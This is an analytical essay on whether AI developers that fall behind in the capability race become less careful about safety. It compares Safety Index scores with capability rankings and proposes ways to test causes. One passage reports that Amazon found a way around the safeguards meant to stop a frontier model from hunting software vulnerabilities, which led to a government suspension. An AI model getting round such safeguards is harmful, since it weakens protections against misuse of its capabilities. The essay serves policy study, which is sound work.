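The table compares each company's overall score from the Future of Life Institute with the ECI of its best model on 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The ECI figures are Epoch AI's September estimates, which cover recent models from all nine companies.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | ECI rank | Safety score | Safety rank | Squared difference in rank |
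|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 1 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 2 | 2.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 4 | 0.87 | 6 | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 152.6 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | 6 | 0.65 | 7 | 1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 7 | 0.88 | 5 | 4 |
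| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 8 | 0.47 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 9 | 0.33 | 9 | 0 |

A *rank correlation* measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* developers whose ranks differ by *d*, the formula is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 12, so *ρ* = 1 − 72/720 = 0.90.

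A *permutation test* shows how easily chance could produce a correlation this high. Nine safety scores can be assigned to nine developers in 362,880 ways, and only 368 of these give a correlation of 0.90 or more. If capability and safety were unrelated, we would see a correlation this high about once in 1,000 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test can't show what causes the link.

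Other reasonable choices give similar results. The correlation is 0.88 with the scores Epoch AI published in May, which put Google ahead of Anthropic. The Risk Assessment grade, the part of the Index closest to safety risk-taking, has a correlation of 0.83 with the ECI. Chance would produce a correlation that high about 5 times in 1,000.

Cultural differences don't explain the result either, since the correlation rises to 0.94 without the three Chinese companies in the Index. All three are behind the leaders, and the Future of Life Institute noted in the summer 2025 edition that it grades companies on self-governance and openness, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. These differences could have created a false link between being behind and scoring poorly.

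The link is weaker when position is measured by Arena ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists March ratings for six of the nine companies. xAI was second, ahead of Google and OpenAI, although its safety score is among the lowest. For these six companies, the correlation is 0.60 with Arena ratings and 0.94 with the ECI. A correlation of at least 0.60 would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

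### Two groups of developers

Much of the correlation comes from the difference between the top three companies and the other six. The Future of Life Institute had already described a "clear divide" between these groups in its winter 2025 edition.

Among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the correlation is 0.5 with Epoch AI's September scores and −0.5 with its May scores. Neither figure means much, because three companies can be ranked in only six ways. Among the other six companies the correlation is 0.71, and one at least that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. If we shuffle the safety scores only within each group, which keeps the top three on top, the overall correlation reaches 0.90 about 5% of the time. There may be a link within the groups, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

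Google's and Alibaba's best models were only about 1 ECI point apart, and their 90% intervals mostly overlapped. Yet Google's safety score was 2.01 and Alibaba's was 0.87. If distance from the frontier were the main cause of risk-taking, the two companies should have had similar scores, so something else must explain most of the difference.

Differences in disclosure are one possible explanation for the low scores. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not return the institute's survey, have the four lowest scores. Z.ai returned the survey and scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba. Careful companies may be more willing to answer because they have more to report, but a company can also lose points by not answering.

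The Current Harms grade should depend less on disclosure, because it draws on outside safety benchmarks and publicly reported incidents. It still correlates with the ECI at 0.82, so differences in disclosure probably don't explain the whole pattern. The order of the developers is different, though, with Z.ai and Alibaba at C-, just below OpenAI and Google at C and well above Meta at D-. This grade also partly reflects technical skill rather than caution.

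Open-weight models could also affect the comparison. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts like its own, because the businesses that use its models can add the safety controls they need. That could explain a low grade for safeguards, but Mistral could still test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it. xAI also received a failing grade, although people could use its best model only through xAI's own service.

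The data shows no sign of the hump shape that some theories predict, in which developers with no chance of winning take less risk. Mistral was 19 ECI points behind, or about 16 months at the frontier's recent pace, and had the lowest score. But one company can't settle the question, especially one that didn't return the survey.

### Do less capable models explain the difference?

Less capable models may need less testing, and the Index doesn't adjust for this. One way to adjust is to compare the laggards in 2026 with the leaders in 2025, when the leaders' models were about as capable as the laggards' are now. The Risk Assessment grade suits this comparison because it covered the same six indicators in both years.

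| Developer and edition | ECI of best model | Risk Assessment grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer 2025 | 143.0 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, summer 2025 | 145.8 | C- |
| OpenAI, summer 2025 | 147.5 | C |
| Mistral, summer 2026 | 142.5 | F |
| DeepSeek, summer 2026 | 149.2 | F |
| Z.ai, summer 2026 | 150.9 | F |
| xAI, summer 2026 | 152.1 | D- |
| Meta, summer 2026 | 152.6 | D+ |
| Alibaba, summer 2026 | 153.6 | F |

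All six laggards got worse grades than the leaders had a year earlier, and five of them had a more capable model than any leader had then. Lower capability therefore doesn't explain their grades.

A follower may still need less testing than the company that first reached the same capability level, because by 2026 the leaders had published a year of results on models this strong. But this argument is weaker for models with public weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

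### Did developers that fell behind become less careful?

Companies differ in many ways besides their position, so it helps to compare each one with its own past. The table shows each developer's safety score in the last three editions and how many ECI points it was behind the frontier at each one. Earlier scores come from the summer 2025 edition and the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 report.

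| Developer | Gap, June 2025 | Gap, early Nov. 2025 | Gap, June 2026 | Score, summer 2025 | Score, winter 2025 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 4.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.7 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Alibaba | – | 5.5 | 8.2 | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Meta | 14.5 | 17.3 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
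| xAI | 6.5 | 3.4 | 9.6 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | – | 9.0 | 10.9 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 5.5 | 5.3 | 12.5 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 19.2 | – | – | 0.33 |

The last two editions seem to support the claim. Meta roughly halved its gap and rose from sixth to fourth on safety, while xAI's gap nearly tripled and it fell from fourth to seventh. The other companies broadly fit the pattern. DeepSeek had the largest increase in its gap and the largest drop in its safety score, while OpenAI and Anthropic barely changed on either measure. Across the eight companies in both editions, the correlation between the increase in a company's gap and the drop in its safety score is 0.88. A correlation that high would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

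This result depends heavily on when we measure position. The winter edition came out in December 2025, and the table uses early November as an estimate of when the institute was collecting its evidence. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and took the lead. If we measure from the end of November instead, the correlation drops to 0.55. Google's position then worsened more than any other developer's by June 2026, but its safety score fell by only 0.07.

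The pattern nearly disappears over the full year from summer 2025 to summer 2026, with a correlation of only 0.26 for the six companies that have both safety scores and ECI figures. DeepSeek and Google lost the most ground, and both improved their safety scores. DeepSeek's large fall in 2026 mostly reversed an equally sudden rise in the previous half-year.

The order of events doesn't support the claim either. A company's gap in November 2025 had almost no correlation (0.05) with the points it lost by the following summer. If being behind makes a developer less careful, the companies with the largest gaps should have lost the most. Meta, which was furthest behind in November, was the only company whose score then rose. For the half-year before November, the correlation is 0.37 across six companies, but chance would produce one at least that high about a quarter of the time.

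However, a developer's position can change in the six months between editions. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, eight weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence, so Meta's better score may partly reflect what the company did after catching up. Two editions a year are too few to show whether a developer's position or its safety practices changed first.

### What changed at Meta and xAI?

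The grades for each domain show what lay behind the two largest changes in rank.

| Domain | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 | xAI, 2025 | xAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D+ | F | D- |
| Current Harms | D+ | D- | D+ | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Information Sharing | D | D+ | C+ | D |

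xAI's Risk Assessment grade rose over the year, even though its overall score fell by almost half. Its largest losses were in governance, information sharing and current harms. These are real weaknesses, but they don't show that xAI tested its models less as it fell behind. Its testing was still poor. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model, and it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

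Meta improved in four domains. It published a more detailed safety framework and extended its bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) to cover catastrophic risks.

Two other changes at the same time could have raised Meta's score without Meta becoming more careful about testing. Meta returned the survey in 2026 but not in summer 2025, while xAI returned it in summer 2025 but not in 2026. Meta also switched from publishing its best model's weights, as it had with Llama 4, to keeping them private with Muse Spark. New money or new managers could also have improved both Meta's models and its safety work.

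### Why did the leaders weaken their promises?

The four companies that weakened or dropped their promises to pause, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have the four highest safety scores. Three of them lead the race, so being far behind can't fully explain why they did so.

Some of the companies now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do. The details of such a clause could help separate the closeness version of the claim from the position version. A clause that lets a company continue whenever a rival is close fits the closeness version, while one that lets it continue only after a rival has pulled ahead fits the position version.

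The companies' recent statements about a wider pause look more like what developers in a close race would say. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But according to the institute, each would stop only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical terms that outsiders could verify. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states likewise pause only if each trusts the other to do the same.

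The retreat from the promise to pause is still weak evidence about how leaders compare with laggards. Four of the laggards have no published safety framework, so they had no such promise to weaken. A company that never promised to pause may be taking more risk than one that promised and then backed out.

The Index's grades also don't reflect much of the retreat. Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, the Safety Frameworks grade rose from C to B- at Anthropic, from C to C+ at OpenAI and from D+ to C at Google. Their frameworks became more detailed while their promises to pause weakened. A researcher who looked only at the grades would conclude that the leaders had become more careful.

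It is also unclear whether the race became closer during this period. The leader's advantage over the second-placed developer on the ECI grew from 1.7 points in June 2025 to 4.0 points a year later, which is evidence against a closer race as the explanation. But public scores leave out withheld models such as Claude Mythos Preview, and managers may have thought the race was closer than it looked from those scores.

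The race tightened soon after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Artificial Analysis found that the number of developers with a model scoring at least 51 on its index rose from two to six between early June and mid-July 2026. Claude Fable 5 led the index, but its lead shrank from four points to one over the eight days to 16 July. If a closer race makes developers take more risks, safety practices at most of these companies should have weakened in the second half of 2026. The next edition of the Index could help test this if it uses the same indicators.

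### Restraint by a follower and by a leader

Moonshot is a follower that gave up some capability for safety. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The Index doesn't cover Moonshot, so the 0.90 correlation doesn't include it.

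The example is only partly reassuring. The previous model scored 33% on the same test, so the new one was far better at hacking even after the cut. Moonshot also published the weights 12 days after the release, so others can try to train the missing skills back in. The company took a precaution it could have skipped, but it still released a much more dangerous model than its last one. Whether it took more or less safety risk than before depends on how much caution the extra danger called for.

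The precaution may also have had little effect on Moonshot's position in the race. Removing one kind of material can leave a model's other abilities mostly intact, whereas several more months of testing would make a follower look further behind. A laggard may therefore accept only the safety measures that don't slow it down. To check this, researchers would need to record how long each precaution delays a developer, as well as whether the developer adopted it.

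Anthropic's recent delay fits the idea that a developer in the lead is freer to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

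Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken the ECI lead by 5 points. The frontier rises about 14 points a year, or 1.6 points in six weeks, so the six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, which makes it harder to judge how far the delay would set Anthropic back. The benefit may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

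Anthropic's caution may have little to do with being ahead. It had the highest safety score in each of the last three editions of the Index, even though it trailed OpenAI on the ECI each time. It also held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, when its best public model was behind. A company with a lasting habit of caution would look careful in any position, and its behaviour while leading can't show what it would do if it fell behind.

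Anthropic's next decision could be more informative. If a rival moves clearly ahead before January and Anthropic still waits, that would count against the position version of the claim. If Anthropic instead cuts the delay short, that would be some of the best evidence so far for that version.

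## Can position be told apart from funding, size and founding culture?

Comparing today's developers with one another can't separate position from funding, size and founding culture. In June 2026, the three leaders were all American and, on the best estimates, had more computing power than any other developer with a published figure. Nine companies are too few to show which of these traits goes with better safety. Following each developer over time removes some of the confounders. Internal documents could remove more, but few are public.

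### Which kinds of developer are missing?

The table covers the nine companies in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The gap is how many ECI points each company was behind OpenAI on 3 June. Computing power is Epoch AI's estimate for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Gap | Funding | Computing power | Country | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | Independent | 1.74 | US | Non-profit, 2015, meant to benefit humanity |
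| Anthropic | 4.0 | Independent | 1.19 | US | Former OpenAI staff, 2021, with safety as a stated purpose |
| Google DeepMind | 7.1 | Division | 1.58 | US | London start-up, 2010, aiming at general AI |
| Alibaba | 8.2 | Division | – | China | Part of a shopping and cloud company |
| Meta | 9.2 | Division | 1.00 | US | Research lab of a social network, 2013 |
| xAI | 9.6 | Disputed | 0.62 | US | Elon Musk's start-up, 2023 |
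| Z.ai | 10.9 | Independent | – | China | University spin-off, 2019 |
| DeepSeek | 12.5 | Independent | – | China | Offshoot of a hedge fund, 2023 |
| Mistral | 19.2 | Independent | – | France | Start-up, 2023, known for open-weight models |

*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, asking whether the top three companies are good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on AI the longest. Tegmark declined to speculate.

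Anthropic fits the second explanation badly. It has the best safety score, but Meta's advertising business earns far more than Anthropic, and Meta's AI lab is eight years older. Nationality doesn't explain everything either, because xAI is American and scored below two of the three Chinese companies.

Many combinations of position and other company traits that would help separate their effects are missing. No Chinese or European company leads, and no leader is short of computing power. No laggard's founders made safety their main purpose. If a company like Anthropic were a year behind and still tested its models thoroughly, that would be good evidence that culture matters more than position. A careless company becoming careful after it took the lead would be good evidence that position matters.

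Size is especially hard to separate from position. Among the five American developers, the rank correlation with the safety score is 0.9 for the ECI and 0.7 for computing power. The ECI's correlation is higher only because it ranks Anthropic second instead of third.

### How much can nine developers show?

Suppose a researcher simply divides the nine developers into three leaders and six laggards. The leaders have the three highest safety scores, so the split is perfect. If position had nothing to do with safety, the three highest scores could belong to any three of the nine companies, and there are

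(9 × 8 × 7)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 84

ways to choose them. Only one matches the leaders, so the permutation test gives a *p*-value of 1/84, or 1.2%.

This test treats a French start-up and a division of Google as interchangeable. A fairer test shuffles the safety scores only among companies with the same kind of funding. If xAI counts as independent, one of the three divisions is a leader, which can happen in 3 ways, and two of the six independent companies are leaders, which can happen in 15 ways. That gives 3 × 15 = 45 arrangements, so the *p*-value is 1/45, or 2.2%.

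Matching on country as well removes the three Chinese companies and Mistral, because there is no Chinese or French leader to compare them with. That leaves Google against Meta, where the leader label can be assigned in 2 ways, and OpenAI and Anthropic against xAI, where the labels can be assigned in 3. The leaders still score higher in both groups, but with only 6 possible combinations the *p*-value is 1/6, or 17%. This comparison therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the difference in safety.

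Using the full ranking helps slightly. The matched groups contain five pairs of developers to compare, and the scores can be shuffled within the groups in 24 ways. Perfect agreement between capability and safety would have a *p*-value of 1/24, or 4.2%. The more capable developer has the higher safety score in every pair except OpenAI and Anthropic. Agreement in at least four of the five pairs occurs in 5 of the 24 arrangements, so the *p*-value is 21%.

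A *p*-value of 0.21 doesn't show that position has no effect, since a large effect could easily go undetected with so few companies. Also matching on computing power or founding purpose would leave hardly any pairs.

The 1/84 figure also assumes that the researcher chose the dividing line without looking at the safety scores. In June, Google was only about 1 ECI point ahead of Alibaba but 3 points behind Anthropic, so someone who saw only the capability scores might not have drawn a line after third place.

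### Where do Meta and xAI belong?

Meta could count as a leader or a laggard, depending on the month and the measure. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked Meta's model fourth in April, behind those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On the ECI, Meta was fifth in June. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) ranked Meta joint third with xAI among American developers. By 2 September, Meta's newest public model had tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

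The September tie can't explain grades from June. It does show that a company's label can expire within months.

The kind of funding is just as unclear for xAI. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI took its new name in July. The Index therefore graded an independent company in its winter 2025 edition and a four-month-old division of SpaceX in its summer 2026 edition.

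SpaceX's acquisition of xAI changed the lab's access to money. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company with billions of dollars in debt and little revenue joining one with lucrative government contracts and a growing satellite business. But xAI is a major expense for SpaceX, while an AI lab might be a small one for Google. SpaceX's prospectus shows that AI accounted for $7.7 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, the AI business lost $2.5 billion in that quarter, and SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion.

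Control of xAI did not change when SpaceX acquired it. The prospectus treats the deal as one between companies "under common control", and Musk can elect a majority of SpaceX's board. xAI's culture may still have changed, because a company can lose the people who ran its safety tests without changing owners. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that a shareholder group complained about staff turnover around the acquisition.

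The table shows the lowest *p*-value that a split between leaders and laggards could produce under each set of labels. The real safety scores produce that value in every case.

| Labels | All nine | Same funding type | Same funding type and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta a laggard, xAI independent | 1/84 | 1/45 | 1/6 |
| Meta a laggard, xAI a division | 1/84 | 1/40 | 1/3 |
| Meta a leader, xAI independent | 1/126 | 1/45 | 1/3 |
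| Meta a leader, xAI a division | 1/126 | 1/60 | 1/3 |

Counting Meta as a leader makes the simple comparison look stronger, because Meta has the fourth-highest safety score. But it weakens the matched comparison, because Google no longer has a lagging American division to be compared with. If xAI also counted as a leader, as its September tie might suggest, every American company would lead and every foreign one would lag, making it impossible to separate position from country. The split in safety scores between leaders and laggards would also no longer be perfect.

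### The case for money and culture

Funding and founding culture may explain the safety scores even if position has no effect. Suppose a company's founders believe early that AI will become extremely powerful. They start sooner, raise more money for chips, and recruit people who share their belief, so they are likely to end up ahead. The same belief gives them a reason to worry about what their models might do. The company then leads the race and tests its models carefully, although neither caused the other.

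The three leaders fit this explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic began with public commitments to making AI beneficial or safe, and DeepMind aimed for general AI years before most companies took the idea seriously. Krishan notes that the heads of all three signed a 2023 statement that AI could cause human extinction. Revenue from a successful model then reinforces the pattern by paying for both the next model and a larger safety team.

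The safety scores are also very stable, as one would expect if they reflected lasting traits. For the eight companies in both editions, the ordinary correlation between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 scores is 0.96. Race positions changed much more. xAI had come within about a month of the frontier in July 2025, but its safety score that summer was 1.23, less than half of Anthropic's.

Spending and management changes may have led to even Meta's improvement, which looks like good evidence for an effect of position. After a disappointing reception for Llama 4, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's first chief AI officer, according to Fortune (2026). Meta also reorganised its AI work and recruited heavily. These changes came ten months before Muse Spark and could have improved both its models and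 its safety work. In that case, Meta would have become more careful even if it had remained far behind.

Funding can't fully explain the differences in safety scores. Capital spending on what is now SpaceX's AI business rose from $0.5 billion in 2023 to $12.7 billion in 2025, according to SpaceX, yet xAI still has one of the lowest safety scores. Some of that money paid for data centers that Anthropic now rents, but a company spending billions on chips can afford a safety team.

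Stated concern about AI isn't enough either, since Musk had warned about its dangers for years before he founded xAI. Sabina Nong, who led the Index's evidence-gathering, told Krishan that Anthropic used to promise to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds, and now says it will consider pausing only if its competitors do the same. Competition might explain that change, which a fixed culture does not.

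Explanations based on culture can also become circular. If a researcher concludes that Anthropic has a careful culture because it tests carefully, culture can't then explain the testing. The Future of Life Institute's Index has a similar problem because one of its indicators is "Company Structure & Mandate", so a company can earn a better overall score directly from how its founders set it up. The Risk Assessment grade avoids this problem, and the three leaders still score highest.

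Lasting differences between companies explain who has the better safety record more convincingly than position does. But falling behind could still make a given company somewhat less careful than it would otherwise be, and the common claim depends on that effect.

### Comparing each developer with its own past

A *fixed-effects* model looks for that kind of change. Its equation is

risk = developer effect + period effect + *β* × earlier lag.

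The developer effect covers anything that stays the same for one company over time, such as a constant founding culture. The period effect covers anything that changes for every company at once, such as a general rise in public concern about AI. *β* is the extra risk that goes with each additional month of lag. Lag is measured at an earlier date than risk because a company has to fall behind before it can react.

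Here is an invented example with a careful developer, A, and a careless one, B.

| | Earlier lag, first period | Earlier lag, second period | Risk, first period | Risk, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | 4 months | 20 | 29 |
| B | 8 months | 6 months | 60 | 59 |

In the first period, B is 7 months further behind than A and takes 40 more points of risk, which would put the effect of position at 5.7 points a month. But much of that difference comes from B's careless culture. Comparing how each company changed between periods removes the influence of culture. A's lag grew by 3 months and its risk rose by 9 points, while B's lag shrank by 2 months and its risk fell by 1 point. The changes in lag differ by 5 months and the changes in risk by 10 points, so the effect of position is 10/5 = 2 points a month. The period effect raised each company's risk by another 3 points.

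The Index has just enough data to try this for six developers, using the capability gap in place of lag. The second column below shows how each developer's gap changed between June and early November 2025. The third shows how its safety score changed between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions.

| Developer | Change in earlier gap (ECI points) | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.0 | −0.03 |
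| Anthropic | −1.1 | −0.01 |
| Google DeepMind | +2.8 | −0.07 |
| Meta | +2.8 | +0.22 |
| xAI | −3.1 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | −0.2 | −0.55 |

Each extra point of gap was associated with a 0.09-point rise in the safety score. If falling behind made developers less careful, the companies whose gaps grew should have lost the most points. The 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.23, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The estimate stays positive if we leave out any one company, but six companies with one change each provide only weak evidence.

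The developer effect removes only what stays constant about each developer, so it can't account for xAI's new owner, Meta's new AI chief, or a company's decision to start or stop answering the institute's survey. The period effect can't fully account for state laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they apply to some developers and not others. A change in these laws could therefore look like an effect of position.

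Reverse causation can also remain a source of bias. Suppose a developer cuts its testing for one release, catches up as a result, and then returns to its usual testing. Its lag and its risk both fall, so catching up seems to have made it more careful. This would bias the estimate towards finding that lagging developers take more risk, so it can't explain why the estimate above points the other way.

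More editions of the Index will help less than their number suggests. If *n* developers each receive *T* grades, and a developer's grades have a correlation of *r* with one another, then for comparing different kinds of developer the grades are worth about

*nT*/(1 + (*T* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For eight companies, two editions and a correlation of 0.96, that is 16/1.96, or about 8.2. The second edition adds almost nothing to a comparison between, say, independent companies and divisions. It is much more useful for studying changes within a company, but only if position and safety both change enough to measure.

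The developers also affect one another. When one takes the lead, all the others fall behind. Some also have business ties. For example, Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, a rival's parent company, which earns money when Anthropic needs more chips. Statistical tests that treat the developers as independent will overstate how much the data can show.

### Events that a developer did not choose

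Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying events outside a company's control that change its position. The company's culture and funding don't cause such an event, so if its safety practices change soon afterwards, position is a more likely reason. But the event must affect safety only through position, and such events are hard to find.

A rival's surprise release comes closest to isolating position from these other factors. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Google's gap grew by 5 ECI points overnight, while its money, staff and owners stayed the same. A researcher could compare Google's testing plans from the week before with what it did in the weeks after. Releases are common enough to provide many cases.

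But companies often set their testing plans well before a launch, so a change might show up only in the next model. A release may also reveal a new danger, which would make rivals more careful, or narrow the gap between the top two developers, which would test the closeness version of the claim instead. And releases can come too close together to study separately. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a single newsletter issue, covers new models from OpenAI, xAI and Meta. If Meta had cut its testing that month, nobody could tell which rival's release was responsible.

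**Chip export controls** have limited the computing power of Chinese developers since October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The government didn't choose its targets by how carefully each company tested its models, so researchers could in principle compare how safety practices changed at Chinese developers and at developers that could still buy the chips.

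The main difficulty is that chips affect safety work directly. A developer with fewer chips may run fewer safety tests because it can't spare the computing power, even if it doesn't care about its rank. The export controls also applied to the whole country at once, so their effects are hard to separate from those of China's own AI regulations, which changed in the same years. There is no good record of safety work from before the controls, because DeepSeek didn't exist in 2022 and the first AI Safety Index came out two years after the controls began.

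Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

In principle, the suspension could show how Anthropic behaves after losing its lead, and how its rivals behave when the best public model disappears. The second question is more promising because OpenAI, Meta and xAI did nothing to cause the order. If position matters, these laggards should have felt less pressure and tested their next models more thoroughly.

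The event is a poor test for Anthropic because safety was the reason for it. The government reportedly acted after Amazon found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from searching for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this justified the order. It describes thousands of hours of testing before launch and argues that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right, the order had less to do with its safety practices, which would make the event a better test.

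The conditions for Fable 5's return confound the test anyway. The law firm Steptoe reports that Anthropic promised to search its models for weaknesses, work with officials on later releases and tell them about misuse. A government laboratory also tested Anthropic's new filter. If Anthropic became more careful in July, the agreement would be enough to explain it. Anthropic's managers also knew that their model was as capable as before, so they may never have felt behind.

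The rivals' response is hard to interpret too. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so this is weak evidence of how OpenAI reacted. Meta and xAI released models about a week after Fable 5 came back. They may have planned their tests before the suspension, or assumed it would soon end. All three had also just seen the government take a rival's product off the market over a weak safeguard, which could have made them more careful whatever their position.

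A cleaner event may still come from Anthropic's rental contract with SpaceX. Either company can end it with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX says the arrangement would let it take capacity back for its own projects. If SpaceX did so, Anthropic could fall behind for reasons unrelated to its safety practices. But the notice period would give Anthropic time to find other chips, and a shortage of chips could again reduce safety testing directly.

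### What would internal documents show?

*Process tracing*, a method from political science, follows a single decision step by step to find out what caused it, so it doesn't need data from many developers. A researcher would take one safety decision, such as dropping a planned test, and look for evidence that managers knew they were behind, discussed it, and dropped the test for that reason.

| Record | Evidence that falling behind was the cause | Evidence against |
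|---|---|---|
| All versions of the testing schedule | The company shortens testing after learning of a rival's better model | It had already shortened testing, or never changed the plan |
| Internal estimates of rivals' models | Managers believed they were behind | Managers believed they were ahead, whatever the public scores |
| Minutes of the release decision | Managers cite a rival's lead as a reason to skip a test | They cite cost, missing staff or low danger |
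| Records of earlier releases | The company ran the same test when it was ahead | It also skipped the test when it was ahead, which suggests culture |
| Budgets and papers for investors | The company could afford to wait | It was running out of cash or had promised investors a launch date, which suggests funding |

These records differ in how much they can prove. Take an investigator who starts with a 50% belief that falling behind caused a decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance of finding an email that openly says so if it is true, and a 2% chance if it is false, perhaps because a manager exaggerated. Finding the email raises the investigator's belief to

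0.5 × 0.20/(0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 91%.

Not finding it lowers the belief only to 45%, because most managers wouldn't write such a thing down. Political scientists call this a *smoking-gun test*.

By contrast, the dates in a testing schedule provide a *hoop test*, which an explanation has to pass but which can't prove it. If falling behind caused the cut, there might be a 95% chance that the records show managers learning of the rival's lead first. If something else caused it, the records might still show that order half the time. Finding that order would raise an investigator's belief that falling behind caused the cut from 50% to only 66%, but finding the reverse order would lower it to 9%.

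Some internal evidence may come out in court. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank. If the case goes ahead, the engineer's lawyers could demand emails about how xAI made safety decisions. A win for the engineer would show that xAI punished someone for raising concerns, but it wouldn't show why xAI took the risks. If the emails showed that managers dismissed the same concerns in July 2025, when xAI was close to the frontier, that would be evidence against position as the cause.

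Developers' published policies are another source of evidence. According to Krishan, OpenAI's promise to pause now has conditions similar to Anthropic's, while Google DeepMind and Meta have dropped their promises. These changes show that at least two leading developers take their rivals' conduct into account. But only the record of a particular release would show whether a rival's lead made a company skip a test.

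Managers' stated reasons also need checking. A manager who wants to skip a test to save money may blame a rival because that sounds more urgent, and one who expects a lawsuit may not mention the rival. Plans written before the decision are therefore better evidence than explanations written afterwards. Researchers should also study releases where the company was behind but kept its full testing plan, because looking only at cases of corner-cutting would make any common pressure seem like the cause.

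Lagging companies are the hardest to study through documents. The Future of Life Institute found no clear channel for whistleblowers at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and it criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company. Documents are more likely to emerge from companies whose staff can speak freely or whose critics can sue. An investigator could therefore find detailed evidence of competitive pressure at the leaders but almost none at the laggards, which are the companies the claim is about.
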